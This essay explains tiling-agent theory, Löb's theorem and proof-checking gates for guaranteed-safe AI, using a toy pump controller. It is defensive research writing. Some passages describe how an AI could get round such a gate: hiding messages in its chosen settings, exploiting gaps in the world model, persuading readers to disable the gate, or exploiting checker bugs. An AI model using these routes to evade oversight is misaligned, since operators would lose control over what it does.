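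With a reflective oracle, agents can hold consistent beliefs about themselves and each other. A1 could ask the oracle how likely A0 is to let the tank run dry tomorrow and get the right answer. But this makes trust easy by giving A1 the foresight that the Vingean principle rules out. A1 learns the result of A0's thinking without doing the thinking, which no physical computer could do for arbitrary programs. Reflective oracles solve the problem of representing a successor, but they don't show how an agent can trust a successor whose output it cannot predict.

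### Trust without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an expected-utility maximiser would leave its later self unmodified. They say that one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99.9% confident that T's theorems are true has not proved □φ → φ in T, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

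Armstrong removed an objection but did not show that any agent would trust its successor. Soares and Fallenstein had also warned that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. There was still no result establishing such trust, and none could hold for every expected-utility maximiser, as a puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows.

Omega, who predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. Once the coin lands on heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows either of the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential, would refuse. If such an agent foresees this, it has a reason to rewrite itself before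 the flip so that it will pay. The theorem about retiring leaders does not cover this case, because it assumes that a successor's situation does not depend on who the successor is, and Omega's payment does depend on that.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes the conflict. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so it pays the $10. In UDT 1.1, it uses its original probabilities to pick a whole policy at once, covering every observation it might make.

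Some actions in Demski and colleagues' model are self-modifying, which means that they fix what the agent will do on some other observation. Each has a harmless twin that looks the same from outside. A robot that can resolder its circuits can also pretend to, without changing anything. For any policy π, one can replace every self-modifying action with its twin and write the changes it would have forced straight into the policy. The result, eff(π), produces the same outward behaviour and contains no self-modification. Let E[π] be the expected utility of following π, by the agent's original probabilities. The first assumption is then:

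**Policy fairness.** If eff(π) = eff(π′), then E[π] = E[π′].

In other words, an agent's reward depends only on its behaviour, not on how it produces that behaviour. For instance, agents aren't penalised for running on a particular kind of chip. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because no theorem of this kind could hold in an environment that penalised agents for staying the same.

**Theorem 1.** Under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

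The proof is that for any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) behaves in the same way without modifying itself, so by fairness it is exactly as good. No self-modifying policy can therefore beat all the others. The theorem allows a tie, in which case the agent may modify itself or not.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. No powerful agent could work that way, because it would have to think through every possible situation before meeting any of them.

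### One decision at a time

In Dai's earlier version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses only its response to the observation it has received and stays uncertain about how it would respond to others. That is compatible with the Vingean principle, but it also means the agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that its other choice is red, red is worth $4.50 to it and green only $1. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 less than it would under the best policy. If the first round also lets the agent press green and rewire itself to press green again, that option is worth $10, so the agent strictly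 prefers to modify itself. A theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

Let π* be the agent's actual policy, and let E[o: a] be the expected utility of doing a on observing o, again by the original probabilities. The second assumption is:

**Policy coordination.** If E[π] ≥ E[π*], then E[o: π(o)] ≥ E[o: π*(o)] for every observation o.

The condition requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good to the agent when considered alone. The button case violates this condition because green-green is the better policy, but green looks worse than red in each round.

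**Theorem 2.** If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never rates a self-modifying action above all the actions that leave it unchanged.

Suppose, for contradiction, that on some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every non-self-modifying action. Then π* contains that action. By fairness, eff(π*) is as good as π* overall. By coordination, the action that eff(π*) prescribes on this observation is at least as good as the self-modifying one. But eff(π*) contains no self-modifying actions, which contradicts the strict preference.

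Demski and colleagues complain that the coordination assumption "plays too large a role". They say the agent's trust in itself rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it already thinks well of its own decisions. The complaint seems right, because the question was how an agent could come to believe that its later decisions will be good, and Theorem 2 assumes most of the answer.

### Knowing how good a move will be before choosing it

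Their Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion with more of the reasoning done by the agent. It restricts self-modification severely: each self-modifying action changes the response to one other observation and cannot force a further self-modification. Suppose that in the morning an agent considers wiring the pump to a particular evening setting. It can compare this with leaving its evening self free to choose:

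1. Wiring in the setting is exactly as good as pretending to do so and having the evening self choose that setting anyway. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.
2. That is no better than the best available pair of a morning action without self-modification and an evening setting.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if the evening self picks "whichever setting belongs to the best pair", even though it does not know which setting that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption faith in joint argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value.
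4. The setting that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best when the agent considers the evening alone. This is a narrower coordination assumption.
5. The agent knows that its evening self will pick whatever looks best by this rule. Leaving the evening self free is therefore at least as good as wiring in a setting.

The agent never needs to know what it will do in the evening, but the third step still requires a lot of it. Suppose the agent values one evening setting at 70 and another at 60, but has not yet finished comparing them. It might reasonably value "whichever setting wins" at 65. It would then rather wire in the setting worth 70, and the argument fails. Faith in joint argmax requires a value of at least 70. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean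 Principle". Deep Blue's programmers expected good moves but could not have given the value of the best one.

Demski and colleagues hope to do better with logical induction, a method developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more computation. So far it fits badly with UDT, because an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything before it has done much computation.

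A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the third step by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the argument, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. In the pump example, ε is 5. If the agent then faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards, its average error tends to zero under suitable conditions.

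The average error can tend to zero while large errors continue, as long as they become rare enough. An agent that badly misjudged its later self on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the guarantee. Such errors hardly matter for most decisions, but a single misjudged and permanent self-modification could end the series of rounds.

The new proof also needs something in place of the omniscience it no longer assumes. One version assumes that the probabilities of the agent's responses in one situation do not depend on what it does in the other, and that one action is best whatever happens in that other situation. Another replaces the independence assumption with a condition the agent can check, but that condition may exclude the best policy. A third drops these assumptions if the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. In the pump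 example, that includes leaving the pump off until the tank is empty. All three versions still allow only one changed response per self-modification, and they assume that parent and successor share one system for forming probabilities. If the successor has its own system, as a smarter one presumably would, the proof has to be redone for the case of one agent judging another.

### Why Demski left the Löbian approach

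Even so, Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He finds probabilistic results strong enough, and the constructions behind them less suspicious than the ones that get around Löb's theorem. He also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents better than acting on proofs does. Finally, he would rather prove safety properties of the system as a whole than prove that every action satisfies some safety condition, which is the aim of the Löbian work. He also wants to show under reasonable assumptions that these properties persist, and examine what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

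The probabilistic approach has its clearest advantage so far in the last part of that plan. If the agent's confidence in its later self is off by ε, its conclusion is off by at most ε. In the Löbian setting, an agent that takes the single unjustified step of adopting the soundness schema for its own theory can prove anything.

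## Why does checking a finished proof avoid Löb's theorem?

The pump's gate never takes that unjustified step. When the AI proposed the setting "on below 50, off at 50 or above", the checker had a finished proof to check. An agent that approves a successor has no such proof, because the successor hasn't found it yet.

### One proof and all proofs

Let Prf(p, φ) be the statement that the text p is a proof of φ in T. For any particular p and φ, T proves

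Prf(p, φ) → φ.

If p is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it isn't, T can reproduce the checker's calculation and prove that p is not a proof of φ, so the conditional holds because its first half is false. Neither case requires assuming that T is sound.

The statement □φ → φ is equivalent to "for every p, Prf(p, φ) → φ". T proves each case of this, but usually not the general statement. For example, let φ be 0 = 1, and suppose T is consistent. For any particular text, T proves that the text is not a proof of 0 = 1. But T cannot prove that no text is such a proof, which is the statement Con(T). Logicians call the separate cases explicit reflection. *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) counts explicit reflection among the principles that arithmetic expresses as a scheme, with one statement per formula, rather than as a single formula.

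A1 needed the general statement, but the separate cases are enough for a gate because it checks texts one at a time, and only after they are written.

### The gate as a formula

Let Safe(x) be the sentence of T which states that output x meets the safety specification in the world model. The gate is then a very short program:

```
gate(x, p):
    write down the sentence Safe(x)
    if p is a valid T-proof of that sentence, release x
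    otherwise, keep the old output
```

The gate has to write Safe(x) itself. If the AI could choose the sentence as well as the proof, it could submit any setting with a proof of 1 + 1 = 2.

T can prove that every released output has a proof of safety, because this follows from the program's text:

x is released → □Safe(x).

If T is consistent, it cannot prove in advance, for all x, that x is safe if the gate can release it. The gate can release x exactly when some proof of Safe(x) exists, so this claim amounts to □Safe(x) → Safe(x). By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given x only if it already proves Safe(x). If T proved it for all x, T would therefore prove that every x is safe, including the setting that switches the pump at 88. But T also proves that this setting is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent, and the gate would release anything.

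Real gates limit the size of the proofs they accept. If a gate accepts only proofs with fewer than a million characters, there are finitely many texts to consider, so T can prove, one text at a time, that none of them would get an unsafe setting released. Such a proof does all of the gate's future checking in advance, and it has far more cases than the universe has atoms. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) studies how long proofs of such limited soundness principles have to be.

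The gate works without any of these general statements. It doesn't have to prove that its own rule is good before applying it to the next text. Whichever consistent theory the gate uses, it may reject some safe outputs because that theory does not prove them safe.

### Who supplies the missing step

The people who use the gate still have to infer "x is safe" from "Safe(x) has a proof", or they would have no reason to rely on it. Löb's theorem does not block this inference, because they hold their belief that T's theorems are true outside T. In effect they reason in T+1, the theory that adds the soundness schema for T, while the gate works in T. A gate that stays unchanged needs only this one extra level, however many outputs it checks, whereas an agent that rewrites itself uses up a level with every rewrite.

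*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes this step an explicit assumption. It proposes a gate, the Airlock, for AI agents that pay, book and send messages on someone's behalf. Each such action needs a proof that it keeps to an agreed contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros, lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate and requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Nobody has rated the hotel, so the statement the agent would have to prove is false and its proof fails. Later, the agent receives an email asking it to send the passport to a stranger's address. It tries, and that proof fails too. The Airlock cannot detect the greed behind the first attempt or the trick behind the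 second, but it only needs to check the proofs.

Their main theorem is that the contract's constraints hold at every instant, whatever the agent requests and whatever it submits as a proof. This is a claim about all future proofs, so it needs an assumption about soundness. They call the assumption "sound checking": if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement holds. The theorem then follows by induction:

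1. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the constraints.
2. Before each action, the checker accepts a proof that the action will preserve them.
3. By sound checking, the action really will preserve them, at least in the model.
4. The model covers everything that can actually happen during the action, so the next action also starts in a state that satisfies the constraints.

Line 3 is the step that A1 could not take. The theorem also assumes that the Airlock runs its program as written and that the routine it runs between actions preserves the constraints. None of the assumptions is about the agent, so people can examine them before choosing an agent. Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their formal development in the proof assistant Lean, whose kernel also checks the agent's proofs. Gödel's theorem also applies to Lean's logic, so if that logic is consistent, it cannot prove sound checking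 for itself, and people have to assume sound checking.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. The system's designers assume that any agent may be wrong or gaming its objective. They do not have to trust the agents or the certificates, but they still have to trust the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, several compilers and translators, the programs that read input files and print verdicts, and the people who review the specifications.

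### When consistency is enough

The soundness schema covers every sentence of T, but the gate requires proofs only of sentences of the form Safe(x). For many of these, believing that T is consistent is enough for people to rely on the gate. Fallenstein's chain of theories used the same fact to let each agent trust its offspring.

For the pump, Safe(x) has the form "for every minute t, P(x, t)", where a program can check P(x, t) for each t. Logicians call such a statement Π<sub>1</sub>.

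**Lemma.** If T is consistent, every Π<sub>1</sub> statement that T proves is true.

As with Fallenstein's theories, a false statement of this form has a counterexample that T can verify, so T would contradict itself if it proved the statement. The argument also works inside T:

1. ¬Safe(x) → □¬Safe(x). If x can fail, some finite calculation shows it, and that calculation can be turned into a proof.
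2. (□Safe(x) and □¬Safe(x)) → □(0 = 1). Two proofs with opposite conclusions combine into a proof of a contradiction.
3. Con(T) → (□Safe(x) → Safe(x)). If Safe(x) has a proof but is false, lines 1 and 2 give a proof of a contradiction, which Con(T) rules out.

Adding the single axiom Con(T) is therefore enough to prove every instance of the soundness schema that the pump's gate needs. Someone who accepts this axiom can prove in advance that every setting the gate will release is safe in the world model. If the gate may have to handle any Π<sub>1</sub> statement, no weaker axiom is enough, because 0 = 1 is a Π<sub>1</sub> statement and its instance of the schema is equivalent to Con(T). *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that even a very weak system of arithmetic can prove a version of this equivalence.

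In the 1920s, David Hilbert based his programme for the foundations of mathematics on the same idea. As *Hilbert's Programme* explains in modern terms, he allowed mathematicians to use theories about abstract or imaginary objects as long as the theories were consistent, because their consequences for "real" statements (roughly, the Π<sub>1</sub> ones) would then be correct. He also hoped to use weak theories to prove that strong ones were consistent, but Gödel's second theorem ended that hope. People who rely on a gate can still use strong theories to prove real statements, but they have to trust that the theories are consistent.

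The lemma holds even if some of the axioms are false. Suppose T is consistent, and add the false axiom "T is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the new theory is also consistent, so every pump setting it certifies is still safe. But if the axioms contradict each other, every setting has a proof and the gate gives no protection.

Some claims about probability are also Π<sub>1</sub>. "The chance that the tank ever overflows is at most one in a million" means that, for every t, the chance of an overflow by minute t is at most one in a million. If a program can compute each of these chances exactly, the lemma applies.

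### When safety is more complicated

Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" for any of the most important requirements on an AI, while formal methods uses the word more strictly. There, every violation of a safety property happens by some definite moment. "After every leak, the alarm eventually rings" is not a safety property in this sense, because however long the alarm has been silent, it could still ring later.

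A consistent theory can prove such a claim even when the claim is false. For example, a consistent theory with the false axiom "T is inconsistent" has the same weakness as the theories that wrongly prove ZF inconsistent. It proves that an alarm set to ring when a search finds a contradiction in T will ring. The alarm never rings, because T is consistent, and no contradiction reveals the mistake, because the theory with the false axiom is consistent too.

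People who want to rely on proofs that something will happen need a stronger belief, namely that T is Σ<sub>1</sub>-sound. A Σ<sub>1</sub> statement has the form "there is an s such that P(s)", where a program can check P(s). *Incompleteness in the finite domain* defines a theory as Σ<sub>1</sub>-sound if it proves no false Σ<sub>1</sub> statement. Σ<sub>1</sub>-soundness is enough for the claim about leaks and the alarm. If T proves that the alarm rings after every leak, T also proves that the alarm rings after a leak at, say, minute 300. That is a Σ<sub>1</sub> statement, so it is true if T is Σ<sub>1</sub>-sound.

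T is Σ<sub>1</sub>-sound exactly when it stays consistent after we add every true Π<sub>1</sub> statement as an axiom, which is a stronger condition than consistency alone. If T falsely proved that the alarm would ring, then "at every later moment, the alarm is silent" would be a true Π<sub>1</sub> statement that contradicts T. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) uses a hierarchy of such conditions. For specifications with more alternations between "for every" and "there is", T must be consistent with all true statements of a more complex kind.

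These beliefs are harder to test than Con(T). If T is inconsistent, someone can in principle show it by writing out a proof of a contradiction. If T is consistent but wrongly proves that an alarm will ring, no amount of waiting for the alarm will show that T is wrong.

Engineers can often avoid the problem by adding a deadline. "After every leak, the alarm rings within five minutes" is a Π<sub>1</sub> statement if a program can check each five-minute period, and it is also closer to what the town wants. Ciliberto and colleagues put a 30-day deadline in their travel contract. But they allow contracts to contain precise statements of any complexity, so they assume full soundness.

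### Proof-carrying code

The idea of attaching a proof to something untrusted is older than guaranteed-safe AI. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed it for operating systems in 1996. They wanted the core of an operating system to be able to run a program from an untrusted source without watching over every step. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, developed the method further:

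1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
2. The producer writes the program and attaches a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The receiver works out from the program a logical statement, the verification condition, which guarantees that the program follows the policy if the statement is provable. It then checks that the attached proof proves this statement.
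4. If the proof is valid, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

As with the pump's gate, the receiver decides which statement the proof must establish. One of Necula's examples is a routine that adds up the numbers in a list, hand-written in low-level code for the DEC Alpha processor. The proof shows that the routine reads only permitted memory and that, if it finishes, the result is an integer. Necula does not guarantee that it will finish, so any violation of the guarantee would have to occur at a particular step of the program. The lemma about Π<sub>1</sub> statements therefore applies.

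The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. A digital signature can identify the author, but trusted authors make mistakes too. If an attacker changes the program or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail. If the check still succeeds, the program still follows the policy and is just as safe to run. The receiver does have to trust the proof checker and the soundness of the policy. Necula argues for the soundness of his example policy with a separate mathematical proof about an idealised processor, so here too the missing step comes from outside the checker.

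This is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For the pump, the hard part was finding a range that the volume never leaves. Once the AI has supplied 44 and 56, the checker only has to confirm a little arithmetic. Necula's producer likewise supplies a loop invariant for loops in a program, which is a statement that remains true each time the program goes round the loop. By contrast, a blind search for a 100-character proof in a 50-character alphabet would have 50<sup>100</sup> texts to try, or about 10<sup>170</sup>.

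Good search methods do far better than this, and nobody has proved that finding a proof must always be much harder than checking one. Ciliberto and colleagues compare the gap to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The gate is equally safe either way. If finding proofs were easy, the AI would produce certificates faster, and the check would stay the same.

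Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a cryptographic version for AI agents. An agent attaches a short certificate to an action, and the receiver can check that the action follows a formal policy without repeating the agent's computation. In some versions the receiver doesn't see the private data involved. But people have to trust the cryptography as well as the logic, and accept a small chance of error. The certificate does not prove that the specification is the right one, as Gabbay points out, and neither does the pump's certificate.

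### Can an agent simply believe its logic?

If people can rely on T without proving it sound, perhaps A1 can too. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this removes the problem. In its view, every agent that acts on its own reasoning already assumes, without proof, that this reasoning is sound, just as people assume without a purely logical proof that the future will resemble the past. An agent that accepts its own proofs on this basis should accept the same kind of proof from anyone else. A1 could therefore leave the search for proofs to a more powerful subordinate and rely on the results.

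The paper keeps this belief out of the agent's formal logic. Whether a logic is sound depends on what its symbols refer to, which the rules for manipulating them don't determine. A chess program whose rules omit castling can follow those rules perfectly and still be wrong about chess. The agent should therefore treat soundness as a hypothesis, test it against experience, and change its logic or its interpretation of the symbols if the hypothesis fails.

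A commenter replied that an agent with this belief still can't trust a copy of itself. An agent that reasons in a logic L and also believes that L is sound has, in effect, a stronger logic, L′. It can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that share its belief in L, because they use L′. The commenter added that the belief "L is sound" can safely become an axiom, but the belief "L, together with this very belief, is sound" generally leads to inconsistency. The commenter also asked how the proposed agent would differ from the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. If the belief doesn't affect what the agent does, the old proofs still apply to that agent.

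The author answered that A1 doesn't need A0 to believe anything about soundness. As long as A0 produces valid proofs in L, A1 can use them. The commenter later regretted having insisted on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, but the two were still talking about different tasks. It helps to separate three things that A0 might do:

- **A0 only hands over proofs.** A1 checks each one, and A0's beliefs make no difference.
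- **A0 runs the pump itself but acts only on proofs in T.** A1's belief that T is sound covers everything A0 does. A1 is now using this belief to make a decision, so it reasons in T+1.
- **A0 may also build successors because it believes that T is sound.** Some of A0's decisions now have no proof in T behind them. A1's belief in T does not cover these decisions, and A1 would need to believe that T+1 is sound as well.

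The author is right about an agent that only hands over proofs, such as the AI behind the pump's gate. That AI could reason in an inconsistent theory, or believe nothing, and the gate would still release only settings that come with a valid proof in T. The commenter is right about an agent that builds successors as A1 does.

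## Does checking outputs remove the need to predict a smarter AI?

The pump's gate doesn't have to predict which setting the AI will propose, because it checks each proposal after it arrives. But the people who install the gate decide to rely on it before any proposal exists, much as Deep Blue's programmers decided to run their machine without knowing its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that as a chess program gets stronger, we become more sure that it will win but less sure of its next move. Similarly, the gate's users want to be sure that the tank will stay within its limits without knowing which settings will keep it there.

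### A statement about every output

The quantifier rule of tiling theory applies to a successor's observations and internal state as well as its actions. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) gives a statement that follows this rule for an agent with a suggester and a fallback policy. The parent has to prove that, for every observation o and every action a, if the successor does a on observing o, then either a is the fallback action or the successor's theory proves that a is at least as good. The statement covers all the successor's possible actions without predicting which one it will take.

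People who rely on a gate use a statement of the same form: for every output x, if the gate releases x, then Safe(x) has a proof. This statement is simpler because it leaves out the AI's observations and internal state.

For the pump, we can state the safety result without mentioning proofs. Every switching point from 16 to 84 is safe, even if the AI picks a new one each minute. Below the switching point, the volume rises by at most 6 and stays under 90, and at or above it, the volume falls by at most 6 and stays at 10 or more. So a gate for this one task could just check that the switching point is between 16 and 84. The argument holds however intelligent the AI is, because it depends only on these numbers. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, give a machine-checked proof that also treats an AI's choices as arbitrary.

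This architecture already appeared in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, where the offspring A0 could take an action only if it passed a proof check. But its parent, A1, had to accept whatever A0 would come to believe by proof, and had to justify this in its own logic. Users of a guaranteed-safe system do not rely on the AI's beliefs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned.

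Even this was only partly new, because Fallenstein and Soares did not fully trust their suggester either. But their checker, theory and description of the environment were parts of the agent, so the agent had to justify trusting them whenever it rewrote itself. In guaranteed-safe AI, people outside the AI control these parts and can leave them unchanged while the AI changes.

### What the output will do

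The gate removes the need to predict the output, but someone still has to predict its effects. Condition 3 of Definition 3.1 requires the world model to cover every potential effect that matters to the specification. This is easy in a toy world. Soares shows that agents can meet his conditions in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots, where the simulation's rules are all the physics there is. Outside a simulation, the difficulty depends on how far an output's effects reach.

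When the AI's output is a number for the pump, the model has to include the tank, the pump and the range of possible draws. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is.

If somebody reads the number, the AI could also use it to communicate. There are 69 whole numbers from 16 to 84, so each choice can carry about six bits, and a long series of settings could in principle spell out a message to the operator. If only the pump receives the number, the model doesn't need to include this effect. Otherwise, the gate can require a proof that the setting is the only one that meets a stricter specification, such as "the safe setting that switches the pump least often, with ties going to the lowest number". The AI can then submit only that setting or nothing.

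Now suppose the AI proposes a control policy, a program that will run the pump for a year using gauge readings, weather forecasts and electricity prices. The program is fully written before it runs, so a proof can cover what it does for every possible series of inputs. The proof still does not depend on how smart the AI is, although a smarter AI may write a program that is harder to prove anything about.

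The model has to be much larger, because over a year mains will burst, gauges will stick and the power will fail. To add just the bursts, suppose the tank starts at 80 and the model allows the draw to jump to 20 for up to five minutes, with at least half an hour between bursts. A fixed switching point of 50 is no longer safe, and of the 69 whole-number settings only those from 78 to 84 pass. The worst case for 78 is a burst that begins when the volume is exactly 78. The pump is off for the first minute and on for the next four, so the tank loses 20 in the first minute and 12 in each of the others, and ends at 10. It regains at least 60 in the next half-hour, which is just enough to survive another burst.

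The policy can also change what the model describes. If frequent switching causes pressure surges that burst old pipes, a model that treats bursts as random is wrong for policies that switch often. The AI's intelligence does matter here, although outside the proof. An AI that searches for the cheapest policy the gate will accept may find one that is cheap because of something the model leaves out, much as the genetic algorithm produced a circuit that used its board as a radio.

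Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger for specifications as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning. The same is true of world models. Even the cleverest AI has nothing to exploit in a model that includes everything that can happen, but if the model omits something, the chance that the omission matters depends on who chooses the outputs.

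The discount for model error, (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, requires a bound on ε that holds for the policies the AI will actually find. Ten years of records from a simple controller may show that the model is almost never wrong, but they cover only what a simple controller does. Anyone who applies the same ε to a much smarter AI is assuming something about where its search will lead, and they can't check that assumption by looking at past outputs.

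**A plan that people will read and act on.** Suppose engineers are replacing the pump's controller, and the AI writes instructions for the staff who will run the water supply in the meantime. The gate receives the finished text, so again nobody needs to predict what the AI will write. But the text affects the tank only through its readers, so the model has to cover what they will do after reading it.

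Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. They mention the alternative of requiring that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which nobody has for a black-box model. This requirement would also make safety depend on the AI's beliefs, which the gate was supposed to avoid.

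A world model can easily leave out the people who read the AI's output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. The agent's world model covers the human body and the environmental causes of disease, but the paper does not list what patients will do with the advice.

### People who may do anything on a list

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic instead, so that the model lists what people might do without attaching probabilities. The pump's model already treats the town's draw this way.

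Suppose an operator will switch the pump by hand for a day, and there will be no bursts. The AI's plan is a card with one number on it. The operator is to turn the pump on when the gauge shows less than that number and off otherwise. The model assumes she may act up to five minutes late each time. The volume can pass the switching point by 6 even without a delay, and it can move another 30 during the delay. The plan is therefore safe if the number is between 46 and 54, and checking this doesn't require predicting when or why she will be late.

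But the gate now rejects a card that reads 60, even though a punctual operator could follow it without trouble. If the model allows a six-minute delay, the volume can move 42 cubic metres in either direction. That requires a range of 84 cubic metres, but the specification allows only 80, so the gate rejects every card. The class of behaviours in the model must therefore be wide enough for the guarantee to be true, but narrow enough for the gate to approve some cards.

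For a card with one number, a class of delays is probably an adequate model of the readers. But a ten-page plan can give reasons, and a reader convinced by them might open a drain valve or switch off the gate. We could include every such action in the model, but then no plan would pass, because the model would allow readers to empty the tank. Locks would help, because the model can leave out opening the drain valve if the operators have no key to it.

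Without such physical limits, people have to choose a narrower class of reader actions and assume that no text that passes the gate will lead readers to act outside it. This is an assumption about what a very capable writer can persuade people to do. The AI's intelligence doesn't appear in the proof, but the proof is worthless if the assumption is false. So checking outputs still requires a prediction about a smarter agent. People have to set a limit on what its writing could achieve, even though they don't need to know what it will write.

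### A week at a time

A certificate for a year has to cover a year's worth of possible events. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI for a limited period instead, which makes the proofs easier because they cover less time. If the AI doesn't pass a new verification by the end of that period, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. People can also watch for signs that the model is wrong and hand control to a trustworthy backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching an AI off is not always safe, for example when it is driving a car.

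The weekly certificate must also show that the backup can take over safely at the end of the week. If the pump took three minutes to stop, a setting could keep the volume within its limits all week but leave it at 88 with the pump running, and no backup could then keep it from passing 90. In the original example, the backup can take over safely because the pump responds at once and the old rule, "on below 50, off at 50 or above", works from any volume between 10 and 90.

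Shorter periods help because people can correct the model between them. They can measure the tank, notice that demand has risen and revise the model, although they must then prove some things again. Without such corrections, 365 daily certificates are exposed to the same compounding model error over a year as a single yearly one.

Some effects also outlast the period when they begin. A policy that runs for one week in June may damage a pump that fails in December, and condition 3 still requires the model to cover that failure. Limited deployment helps even less with written plans, because we can't make people forget what they have read.

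### Are the useful outputs the far-reaching ones?

The three outputs suggest the objection that guarantees are easiest for the outputs that matter least. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* raises it about another restricted AI, which would only report whether statements have proofs in set theory. It advises anyone who proposes such a system to explain exactly how it would save the world, because the details often show that the proposed use is either not very safe or not very useful. A plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy might do more to save the world than a pump setting, but its effects depend on how millions of people act. The design of a new AI could have even wider effects.

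Dalrymple and colleagues answer the claim that the world is too complex to model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI reliably carries out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good reply to someone who thinks prediction is hopeless in principle, but it doesn't show that people could write down or audit such a model, which they would need to do before relying on the gate. An AI can also correct its course as it carries out a plan, which takes less foresight than a proof that covers everything in advance.

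They reply more modestly that narrow outputs can be very useful. They list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time. They also think that verified software could protect water supplies, power grids and nuclear plants from cyberattacks. Once good specifications and verification methods exist, each further system should take less work to verify, which could let many narrow guarantees accumulate.

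I expect most of these cases to resemble the pump, because the important limits are on what a machine can do. But Dalrymple and colleagues also list an AI that devises geoengineering schemes to stabilise the climate, with a world model of how the climate responds to different interventions. Governments would have to read such a scheme, argue about it and carry it out for decades, so a proof of its safety would also need a model of those governments.

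## Why do people trust the small programs that check proofs?

A gate is no more reliable than the program that checks its proofs, even when the outputs have narrow effects. If some text makes the pump's checker accept a proof of 0 = 1, an AI that finds the text can get any setting released. Such a text can exist even if T is consistent, because programmers can make mistakes when they turn the rules of T into code. Logicians have examined the standard axioms for about a century, so an error is more likely to be in the code than in the axioms.

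Dalrymple and colleagues rely on a proof checker of a few hundred lines of code. Most experience with such checkers comes from proof assistants, programs that give people a lot of automatic help in writing formal proofs.

### Keeping the trusted part small

A proof assistant contains search procedures, editors and libraries, and nobody could vouch for all of it. Its designers therefore try to make the correctness of a theorem depend on only a small part of the code.

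Robin Milner built an early proof checker, LCF, at Stanford in 1972. It stored every proof in full and tended to run out of memory. Later that decade, at Edinburgh, he and his colleagues removed the need to store proofs by designing a programming language, ML, in which theorems are a special type of data that only a few functions in the kernel can create. One such function takes the theorems x → y and x and returns the theorem y. Other code can call these functions in any order, but the language rejects any program that would create a theorem another way. A bug in a search procedure may therefore prevent it from finding a theorem, but can't make it create a false one. HOL Light and Isabelle still work this way.

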